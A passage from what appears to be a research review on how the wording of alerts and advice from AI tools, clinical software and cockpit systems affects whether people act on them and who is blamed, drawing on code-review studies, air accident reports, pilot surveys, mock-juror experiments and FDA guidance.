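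Lin and colleagues' sample leaves out even more, because only 31,073 of 332,693 CodeRabbit comments, about 9%, got a reply from a developer. Developers may reply mainly to explain why they disagree, and just fix the code when they agree. Lin and colleagues also used a language model to sort the replies and told it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed to act or called in a colleague. Asking CodeRabbit for clarification would therefore count as a rejection.

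The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted, measured consistently, rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. In Sun and colleagues' data, one tool's comments led to changes 5.5% of the time when it used GPT-3.5 and 16.4% of the time when it used the newer GPT-4. Current models are much stronger than either, so the low rates from 2025 are a poor guide to how programmers would respond today.

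### Why programmers reject comments

Developers' reasons show that many of the comments they rejected were correct. Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections as follows.

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another way of writing it | 18.3% |
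| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and did not need it yet. The comment was technically right, but the developer had a good reason to reject it. In another case, CodeRabbit warned that a program might load pages forever. The developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end.

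By the developers' account, about 24% of the comments that got replies described a problem that did not exist, which is much lower than the rejection rate of 56%. But some developers may have dismissed a real fault because they misunderstood the comment, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the rejected comments would have prevented failures.

Cynthia and colleagues found similar reasons in their sample. Deliberate design choices accounted for 112 of the 470 discussions and incorrect suggestions for 67. Core developers, who had done the most work on a project, made 81 of the 112 design objections. They know why the code was written as it was, information the tool often lacks. In Sun and colleagues' study, valid AI comments led to changes 16% of the time for programmers who were fairly new to a project and 3% for the most experienced. As with the nurse practitioners, the difference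 could mean that newcomers make more mistakes, that they defer more, or both.

Lin and colleagues suggest filtering out comments that developers are likely to reject. In a test, their best filter caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If developers would reject 56 of 100 comments, this filter would hold back about 72 comments, including 49 that would have been rejected and 23 that developers would have accepted or discussed, which is about half of the useful ones.

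Such a filter also learns what developers dislike, which only partly overlaps with what is wrong. If a team regularly dismisses correct security warnings, the filter will learn to hide them. A hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts would run the same risk, and in Nanji and colleagues' study it could have lost the kidney alert along with the allergy alert. Judging a sample of comments or orders independently would take more work but would avoid training the software on people's mistakes.

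### Questions and ready-made corrections in code review

None of the three studies compared AI comments worded as questions with comments worded as instructions. Cynthia and colleagues sorted comments into 15 types, including questions about design and implementation, but did not report how often developers resolved comments of that type. Lin and colleagues had no category for questions, but they cite earlier research at Microsoft in which developers found human reviewers' comments unhelpful if they merely asked a question. Those questions may have helped the reviewers understand the code without pointing to any error, so the finding is weak evidence about questions designed to expose a mistake.

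The most concrete form of telling is to put the corrected code in the comment, and developers in these studies responded to comments with code more often. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers resolved or acted on 75.5% of comments with code they could insert directly and 64.6% of those without it. Sun and colleagues found a larger difference. AI comments that were more than half code led to changes 23% of the time, compared with 4% for comments with no code.

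Developers can accept ready-made code with less effort and less thought. These figures show that it increases compliance, but not whether the accepted changes were good. An AI tool may also be more likely to offer code when the problem is simple, and developers would have acted on those comments anyway. In Cynthia and colleagues' statistical model, offering code was the strongest predictor of success, but the model as a whole predicted developers' responses only slightly better than chance.

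Asking for a review seems to help too. One of Sun and colleagues' tools could run automatically or only when a programmer requested it. Its valid comments led to changes 6.8% of the time when it ran automatically and 12.8% of the time when it ran on request. The difference may come from the programmers, since those who request a review probably expect to change something. A tool that runs only on request also misses errors that nobody suspects, which these rates don't measure.

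In code review, developers can also question the AI tool. One developer in Cynthia and colleagues' sample asked a tool whether it was sure of a warning and told it to check where the file was used. In a case that Sun and colleagues describe, CodeRabbit suggested testing that the first and last time points in a data set stayed exactly the same after the program thinned the data. An experienced developer objected that rounding would make an exact match fail. The tool then proposed a check that allowed a small difference, and the developer adopted it. The developer was right to reject the first suggestion, but a record of only that rejection would leave out the better check that resulted from the objection.

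## Accident reports and pilot surveys on hints, questions and commands

Usage records show what people did after an alert but rarely what they said to each other. Air accident investigators often have a cockpit voice recording, which preserves the words of a warning, the reply and the time between them. In the three accidents below, a person or device detected the problem while there was still time to prevent the harm.

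### Air Florida Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, a Boeing 737 took off from Washington in heavy snow, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 people on board and four on the bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), found that the pilots had left the engines' anti-ice system off. Ice blocked the probes that fed the main power gauges, so the gauges showed take-off power when the engines were producing much less.

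The first officer was flying, but only the captain could abandon the take-off. As the aircraft began to accelerate, the first officer said, "God, look at that thing, that don't seem right, does it?" and then, "that's not right". The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning their speed in knots. The first officer said, "Naw, I don't think that's right." He said "maybe it is" about nine seconds later, and "I don't know" after the captain called out 120 knots.

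His first remark ended in a question and the others stated a doubt, but none of them said to stop. The NTSB concluded that he had expressed his doubt clearly but not assertively, and that the captain "might have been prompted" to act by more assertive remarks. About 20 seconds passed between his first remark and the call of 120 knots, and the Board calculated that the crew could have stopped on the runway at any point up to that speed.

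The captain had reasons to carry on. The controller had asked for no delay because another aircraft was about to land. Both engines gave similar readings, and the Board thought the captain probably blamed the cold for anything odd in them. A more specific question might have been harder to dismiss, since the gauges for engine speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow all read lower than normal. But pilots did not have to work out target values for those gauges before take-off, so the crew might still not have known whether anything was wrong.

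The crew did not need to settle the question before stopping. According to the Board, an observation that something is not right is reason enough to stop, and the pilots can analyse the problem before a second attempt. When stopping causes a delay and continuing may kill dozens of people, an instruction is the better choice under the model of an alert's value, even from a first officer who is often wrong.

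The first officer had suggested an action earlier, which had not worked either. *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Ute Fischer's report to NASA, quotes more of the conversation. While they waited to take off, the first officer said, "Let's check those tops again since we've been sitting here awhile." The captain replied that he thought they would get to go in a minute. The report attributes the first officer's failure to his indirect speech, but this remark was a fairly plain suggestion.

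Just after take-off, the aircraft also warned the pilots with its stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column when a stall is near. The captain called "Forward, forward" to get the nose down, but the pilots were slow to add power, probably because they believed the engines were already at their limit. In the Board's simulation, full power at that moment would probably have saved the aircraft. The pilots responded to the warning with a remedy that fitted their mistaken belief about the engines, as pilots with a misleading status display did in the icing experiment.

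### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

Before the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew received clear but conflicting instructions from a machine and a person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths. Both had TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. The times in the table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

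| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS in both aircraft announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says climb"; the commander replies, "He is guiding us down"; the copilot asks, "Descend?" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
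| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to increase its climb; the copilot says again that it says to climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew also descended, because they obeyed the controller. He was working alone at two workstations, did not know about the TCAS instructions and had noticed the conflict too late. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

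The BFU judged the copilot's remarks "not assertive enough" to make the commander consider them fully. The copilot sat behind the other pilots and had no official role on the flight, while the commander was an instructor. The copilot's question, "Descend?", addressed the central problem, but the controller's second call cut the discussion short.

More forceful wording might have helped, but it would not have made clear to the commander which instruction took priority. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions, but another paragraph prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The crew had trained with a guide that described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, and none of them had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

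TCAS normally coordinates its instructions, so if one crew is instructed to climb, the other is instructed to descend. The BFU thought the commander might also not have known this well enough, though it could not establish why he acted as he did. If the copilot had added, "The other aircraft is probably descending too," the commander would have had a reason to change his mind. The copilot had only 33 seconds, though, and such a sentence is much easier to think of afterwards.

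Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation blog, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted that rule in November 2003. The rule settled which instruction has priority, but the radar data from European airspace show that pilots still often fail to fly TCAS instructions as required.

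### The overdose in San Francisco

The July 2013 overdose at the University of California's children's hospital in San Francisco involved several checks. Staff overrode a correct alert and trusted a misleading confirmation. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy and needed one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic. The ordering software applied its default unit for small patients, milligrams per kilogram, to a number meant as milligrams, multiplying the dose by his weight, from one tablet to 38½.

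A pop-up warned of the overdose. Robert Wachter, a physician at the hospital who wrote a book about the case, writes in a passage quoted by EyeWorld that the doctor had a long task list and more sick children to see. She took the pop-up for "yet another annoying one with no clinical significance" and clicked out of it. According to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, the hospital also required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse, but the order went through. A robot then packed the tablets. The hospital's chief executive had called the robot "the first important step in eliminating the potential for human error" when it was introduced, according to Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr's blog.

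The last check was the nurse, Brooke Levitt, who had worked there for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed large to her and she considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He had a seizure but survived.

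Levitt wanted to know whether 39 tablets was a safe dose, but a barcode check only compares the medicine with the order, so it will confirm any dose the order contains. Wachter told GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) that people defer to technology because it is usually "righter than we are". The doctor knew from experience that most pop-ups are false alarms and ignored a correct one. The nurse trusted a barcode check that missed the error because, in her experience, most of them are right.

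A question on the screen, such as "Why does this patient need 39 tablets?", might have stopped Levitt, but she had already asked herself something similar and answered it with the research programme she imagined. A question that required a fact, such as the name of the study, would have been harder to answer with a guess.

The hospital's own analysis found many contributing causes. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a summary by a pseudonymous physician, lists among them a complicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, alert fatigue, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. With so many causes, we cannot conclude from this case that different wording at any one step would have prevented the overdose.

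### How pilots correct each other

Researchers have surveyed pilots because accident reports cannot show how pilots usually word their corrections. For *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 pilots from three large US airlines written descriptions of eight incidents in which the pilot flying had made a mistake. That pilot was a first officer in the versions captains read and a captain in the versions first officers read. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say.

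In one incident, the other pilot is flying towards a thunderstorm 25 miles ahead. The table gives examples of the six ways to get that pilot to act. The last column classifies them as asking, informing or telling.

| Form | Example | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Telling |
| Obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Telling |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Telling |
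| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Asking |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Telling |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | Informing |

Captains mostly used commands and first officers mostly used hints. In riskier incidents, commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. First officers also became more direct. Their combined use of commands, obligation statements and suggestions rose from 24% to 47%, according to Fischer, but hints remained their most common single form. In high-risk incidents they hinted more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing, as politeness theory predicts, although the captain needed a clear warning just as much.

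These results mainly contrast telling with informing, because a hint states a problem without asking anything. Questions were more common in a smaller study that used different categories and compared women with men of similar experience. In that study, first officers offered to act ("Should I ask…?") in 14% of their requests. In another 13% they checked what the captain wanted, as in "Do you still want V-Ref + 15?", which politely draws attention to the approach speed. Women and men chose similar forms, so rank mattered more than gender.

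A survey of 376 pilots from three European countries found a similar pattern, with smaller differences between the ranks. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than their American counterparts. First officers often hint to captains, but in one of the three countries they switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

The pilots wrote down their first reactions without time pressure, and could not show what they would say if the captain ignored them. A first officer who writes a hint on paper might give a command ten seconds later in the air. But the Air Florida first officer became less certain as the captain carried on.

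The surveys also affect how to interpret the accident reports. Suppose first officers give 1,000 warnings, of which 800 are hints and 200 are commands, and captains wrongly ignore 5% of each. Investigators would find 40 ignored hints and 10 ignored commands, even though both failed at the same rate. To know whether hints are worse, they would also need to count the flights on which a captain heard a hint, corrected the mistake and landed safely, which accident reports don't cover.

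Fischer cites Charlotte Linde's 1988 analysis of crew conversations, in which captains followed a first officer's suggestion less often if the wording was indirect. First officers may have been more direct when the problem was more obvious, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

### Which wordings pilots rated as effective

In a further study, Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to imagine they had just made the mistake themselves and to rate possible corrections from 1 to 9. Captains rated the corrections as if a first officer had said them, and first officers rated them as if a captain had.

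Captains and first officers both rated obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. An obligation statement names the action, as a command does, but appeals to the crew's shared responsibility instead of rank. Both groups also rated preference statements highly. Captains rated hints from first officers above commands from them, while first officers rated captains' hints below obligation statements.

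Fischer and Orasanu do not list queries among the highly rated forms, and first officers rated captains' queries significantly below obligation statements. But the query in the storm example assumes that the other pilot already intends to turn and asks only which direction, so these ratings are hardly a test of questions that make someone reconsider a plan.

Adding a reason raised the ratings overall. The pilots judged "We are too far left of centerline for parallel approaches - correct right immediately!" to be as direct as the bare command, but the reason also lets the listener check whether the command makes sense. Fischer warns that an unexplained command from a captain may discourage the first officer from checking it, which is overreliance on a person rather than an AI. An alert can easily include a reason. AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya did, although clinicians still did not follow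 all of the advice.

The ratings have a serious weakness as evidence about safety. Fischer and Orasanu defined the most effective correction as "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", and the least effective as tactless, excessive or inappropriate. Commands were bound to lose points under that definition, whether or not they would have made the pilot act faster. In an emergency, a faster response might be worth some damage to the crew climate.

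Captains rated hints highly, but in Linde's analysis captains were less likely to act on indirect suggestions. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Sabouri and colleagues were also poor judges of which advice helped them. The ratings are probably a better guide to which corrections people will tolerate than to which ones they will follow.

### Moving from a question to a command

Crews can switch between styles. In graded assertiveness, a technique taught to pilots and hospital staff, the speaker starts gently and becomes more direct if nothing changes. One version has four steps, called probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The Air Florida first officer could have used them like this.

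| Step | Possible words | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Do those engine readings look right to you?" | Asking |
| Alert | "The power gauge is normal but the other gauges are low." | Informing |
| Challenge | "We should stop and check the engines." | Telling |
| Emergency | "Stop now." | Telling |

The two-challenge rule sets when to escalate. In the cockpit, a pilot who challenges the other twice without an adequate response takes control, because the other pilot may be incapacitated. In the version taught in hospitals, staff voice a safety concern at least twice and, if the response is still unsatisfactory, take stronger action or go to someone with more authority.

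Flight 90 shows how tight the timing can be. If each of the four steps took five seconds, including waiting for a reply, the first officer would have said "Stop now" at about 120 knots, the highest speed at which the Board mentioned a safe stop. He would have done better to skip the first two steps. He challenged the captain more than once, but the captain answered him, so it is debatable whether the cockpit version of the rule would have applied. The captain also had his own hand on the throttles.

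A more recent accident shows what can happen when someone stops at the first step. In January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo aircraft was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions when its wing flaps failed to extend properly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, meaning abandon the landing and climb away. He dismissed the idea, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway, injuring them both. She told investigators that the question was her way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around.

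The captain could easily have heard it as a request for guidance. He had flown almost 14,000 hours and she had flown about 2,100, and other captains said she often asked about skills she already had. If someone asks many questions when nothing is wrong, colleagues have less reason to treat the next one as a warning. The same can happen with software that questions every tenth order.

Being more direct might not have been enough in this case either. The stick shaker went off several times, and at 500 feet another system gave the command "pull up". The procedure for both warnings was to apply maximum power immediately, but the captain continued the approach.

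The NTSB responded by recommending role-play or simulator exercises in which first officers practise being assertive and captains practise supporting them. It argued that lectures do not give pilots the practice and feedback they need. Crashes are too rare for a trial to easily show whether such training prevents them, so the case for it rests mainly on accidents like this one and on evidence that first officers often stay silent. In a survey of 249 British airline pilots that the NTSB cited, nearly 40% of the first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern.

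### What carries over to a machine

First officers start gently partly to avoid conflict with a superior, but software has no career or pride to protect. A gentle start also makes sense because the speaker may be wrong or the listener may know something the speaker doesn't, and these two reasons do apply to software. Its designers should therefore choose the first step based on the alert's precision, the time available and the harm a mistake could do. If only seconds are left, the software should start with the command.

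TCAS already escalates its warnings without asking a question. At Überlingen it announced traffic, instructed the crew to climb 14 seconds later and strengthened the instruction 28 seconds after that. The commander still followed the controller. Among people, part of a command's force comes from the speaker's rank. A machine has no rank unless rules give it one, as the rule that puts TCAS above the controller did.

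Repetition is harder to transfer from people to software. When a colleague repeats a concern after hearing the answer, the listener learns that the answer did not satisfy them. Software may show the same box again without having processed the answer. In the New York records, clinicians who had overridden a reminder usually overrode it again when it came back. A second alert therefore needs to respond to what the person said. If a doctor orders penicillin and reports that the patient took it safely last month, the software should withdraw the objection. If the doctor does not know what the earlier reaction was, the software could recommend another drug.

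Having no face to lose could help software most at the final step of the two-challenge rule, going to someone else. Levitt did not want to bother a busy head nurse, but software would not have that reluctance. It could send an extreme dose to a second person with the question "Is 39 tablets at once intended?" The choice of person would matter, because a pharmacist had already approved the order, and someone who receives many such questions may start clicking "yes".

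## Who is held responsible when a person follows or overrides the machine

Doctors who get an alert may consider the risk of a lawsuit as well as the patient. Few malpractice cases about AI advice have gone to trial, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analyzed 1,356 US adults' responses to a scenario about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant a lower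 risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay juries for such cases. The table sorts the ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

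| Who gave the ratings | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. A doctor who rejected advice to give the unusual dose gained the 0.68 points but not the 1.22, and so was rated lower than a doctor who accepted it.

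The 2023 US sample showed the same pattern, which Tacconelli and colleagues call a replication. But agreeing with the AI made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The effect may have shrunk because people had become more aware that AI makes mistakes, or because the samples and the wording of the rating differed.

The German doctors were more lenient overall. They took off 0.76 points when a doctor disagreed with the AI by giving the unusual dose and 0.24 when a doctor disagreed by giving the standard one, but there were so few German doctors that the difference could be due to chance.

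The AI named a dose in every version, so neither experiment shows whether stating a fact or asking a question would have influenced the ratings as much. The patient's injury also made rejected advice look right in hindsight. In real hospitals, most patients whose doctors override a false alert come to no harm and never sue.

### When the radiologist overrules the AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a case closer to an error alert, in which the AI finds something and the doctor does not. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. These are the results for the brain bleed.

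| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case involved no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clear results were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time. It helped the radiologist's defence a little if the AI also missed the bleed, but hurt the defence much more if the AI found it. Bernstein said that people who knew an AI made errors had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

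The relevant figure for an error alert is its precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A hospital that measured this could show a court, for example, that doctors saw nine false penicillin alerts for every correct one. Without such a figure, jurors may hear only about the one alert that was correct.

This gives doctors a reason to obey bad alerts. Suppose a penicillin alert is right 10 times in 100. A doctor who overrides all 100 alerts gives 90 patients the best drug and 10 a dangerous one, and any of those 10 could show the alert to a jury. A doctor who cancels all 100 penicillin orders gives 90 patients a second-choice antibiotic unnecessarily. Some of those 90 may get an infection as a result, but few could trace it to the alert. The second doctor is probably safer in court, even though telling is worse than silence at that precision under the alert-value model's original assumptions.

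How the radiologist used the AI also affected the jurors' judgement. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study in which 282 people read about a similar missed bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of these mock jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the warning.

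Having people decide before seeing the AI's advice was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, so a workflow that helps a radiologist in court could also improve the reading, but it requires reading each scan twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that fear of disagreeing with the AI leads to follow-up tests, which cost patients money and cause them worry.

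An alert that appears after a doctor places an order follows the same sequence as the two readings. But clicking "continue" leaves no evidence that the doctor looked again, while answering a specific question might. A mock-juror study could test this by giving some jurors a record with a click and others a record with a written answer.

### Two ways responsibility can move

An instruction lets the person who follows it say that the machine decided. If the screen showed "Cancel this order" and the patient then did badly on another antibiotic, the doctor could blame the instruction. The ratings of the chemotherapy cases suggest that this defence works to some extent, since people judged doctors more kindly when the doctors had followed the AI.

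Orders can also change how responsible people feel. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) studied volunteers who gave another volunteer painful shocks, either on a commander's orders or by choice. It used the perceived timing of an action and its effect as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. This sense was weaker in people following orders and also in the commanders who gave them, so it did not simply pass from one person to the other. An instruction on a screen may have a much smaller effect than a person's coercive order to hurt someone.

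Observers do not accept every instruction as an excuse. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to generate money, and the person chose to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the person more than the AI, but when the roles were reversed, they blamed the AI more than the person. An instruction such as "cancel this order" leaves the person far less choice than "generate money", so it should be a better excuse.

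Observers seem to shift nearly as much responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports how much responsibility observers shifted to the adviser when someone had followed selfish advice. The average score was 37.8 for human advice and 35.7 for AI advice, a small but statistically significant difference.

Software that asks about a possible error, rather than stating it, can shift responsibility towards the person. Suppose the software has found a record that a patient collapsed after taking penicillin, but asks the doctor only, "What happened when this patient last took penicillin?" The doctor types "mild rash, years ago" from memory and prescribes it, and the patient collapses again. The log contains the software's question and the doctor's wrong answer. A court could conclude that the software worked properly,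 although it did not show the doctor the record that would have prevented the mistake.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

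A doctor who gets an alert usually controls the order, so some blame for a wrong override is fair. The term fits better when the hospital has buried the correct alert among dozens of useless ones, or when the software asks about a danger without showing what it found. Designers could reduce the problem of undisclosed findings by having the software state the known fact before asking the question. They could also have the log record what the screen showed and how many other alerts the doctor had received that day.

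A logged answer can also protect the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice and give a reason beyond the advice itself. It also relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. A written reason such as "took amoxicillin in March without a reaction" would help in such a claim, but a default option picked from a menu would not. Accountable justification puts both kinds of answer on record.

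### Whether the wording changes the blame

No experiment seems to have compared the effects of questions and instructions on blame or felt responsibility. The closest is *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), in which 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. An AI assistant communicated either by vibrating the steering wheel or by speaking, and the responsibility ratings for the two versions were almost identical.

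The study by Longin and colleagues only loosely compares informing with telling. They describe the spoken messages as instructions in one place and as information in another, and the assistant never asked a question. Still, the similar ratings suggest that giving an alert a voice does not by itself make people blame the driver less.

After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, when the AI assistant was active than when it was switched off. In a follow-up with 194 people and a warning system without AI, the drop was 17 points. The confidence interval for that average difference, roughly 6 to 29 points, excludes zero, although Longin and colleagues treat the result as no effect because their main statistical test was not significant. People may therefore excuse a driver somewhat for relying on any warning system, with or without AI.

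The AI's contribution seems to matter more than how it communicates. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly because it underweighted mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
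|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision, which the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's share of responsibility fell by more than a point from the first row to the second, as the AI moved from informing to telling. But the reviewer in the first account had also assessed the evidence independently. Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene together, so they cannot attribute the drop to the recommendation alone. A better test for error alerts would keep the reviewer's work the same and change only the alert's wording.

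Working with an AI may make people take more responsibility for mistakes, even though they could blame the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about mistakes in processing bank loans, with about 1,800 participants in total. In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined that they were on the team that had made the mistake. These participants took 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions.

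This does not contradict Liu and Li, because an AI that recommends a decision can take some responsibility from a person, but less than a human colleague would. In that case, a hospital that sends a doubtful order to a second prescriber may weaken the first doctor's sense of responsibility more than an automated alert does, although imagined bank loans differ greatly from hospital orders.

Interviews provide a little evidence about challenges to the user. In *It makes you think* (2025), people made shortlists with an AI that also displayed "provocations", short texts that challenged its suggestions. The researchers suspected that these let some users feel less responsible for thinking of unusual cases. Other users wanted to do some of the thinking and valued making the final decision. A doctor whose software always asks about allergies might similarly stop checking for them, which would be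 dangerous if the software failed to ask.

People whose errors are corrected can also lose the trust of those they serve. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course timetable with an adviser, who in some versions failed to notice an invalid choice. Trust in the adviser fell after an error, even though it was always corrected, and trust in the AI did not rise when it made the correction. It made no significant difference whether the AI stepped in automatically or the adviser called on it, but with six groups of about 26 people each, only a large difference would have shown up.

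### The US guidance on specific directives

In the United States, the wording of an alert can help determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software also cannot analyse medical images or signals. The AI in the radiology lawsuits would therefore be a device however it worded its findings.

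Wording matters most for the third criterion, which covers software that supports health professionals or gives them recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of this criterion in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the software must provide information and options that inform a decision, must not provide a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and must not be intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

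By that test, a statement that the record lists a penicillin allergy should qualify, and so should a list of other antibiotics. "Cancel this order" probably would not. Rephrasing an instruction as a question should make little difference if it still names the treatment, as in "Wouldn't cefazolin be better?" A question about the patient's last reaction names no treatment and looks much safer for the maker.

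The previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about recommendations. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that it treated a single selected answer, instead of a list of options, as a specific output. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules when software gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends a particular approved drug for the professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has not explained how it will judge that only one option is appropriate.

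A maker that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has an incentive to show facts, options and reasons instead of commands. The icing experiment supports this for unreliable systems, since wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display. But the new exception depends on what advice is medically appropriate, not on how often the alert is right. Avoiding penicillin may be the only appropriate advice for a patient with a severe allergy to it, even though the software is usually wrong about which patients have one.

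Evidence is also mixed on the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. When a citation seemed to support the AI, the dermatology physicians corrected more of their errors but also gave up more right answers.

Urgent decisions are the hardest to fit into the guidance. The 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The FDA removed most of that language in 2026, but Hardian Health points out that several examples still treat urgent use as disqualifying. A company that makes an urgent alert may soften its wording to keep the exemption, even though a busy team could benefit from a plain instruction. The company can still sell an alert that gives direct instructions, but only as a regulated device. That requirement is reasonable if regulation leads to better evidence that the instructions are right, but it gives small companies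 a financial reason to choose the vaguer alert.

### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

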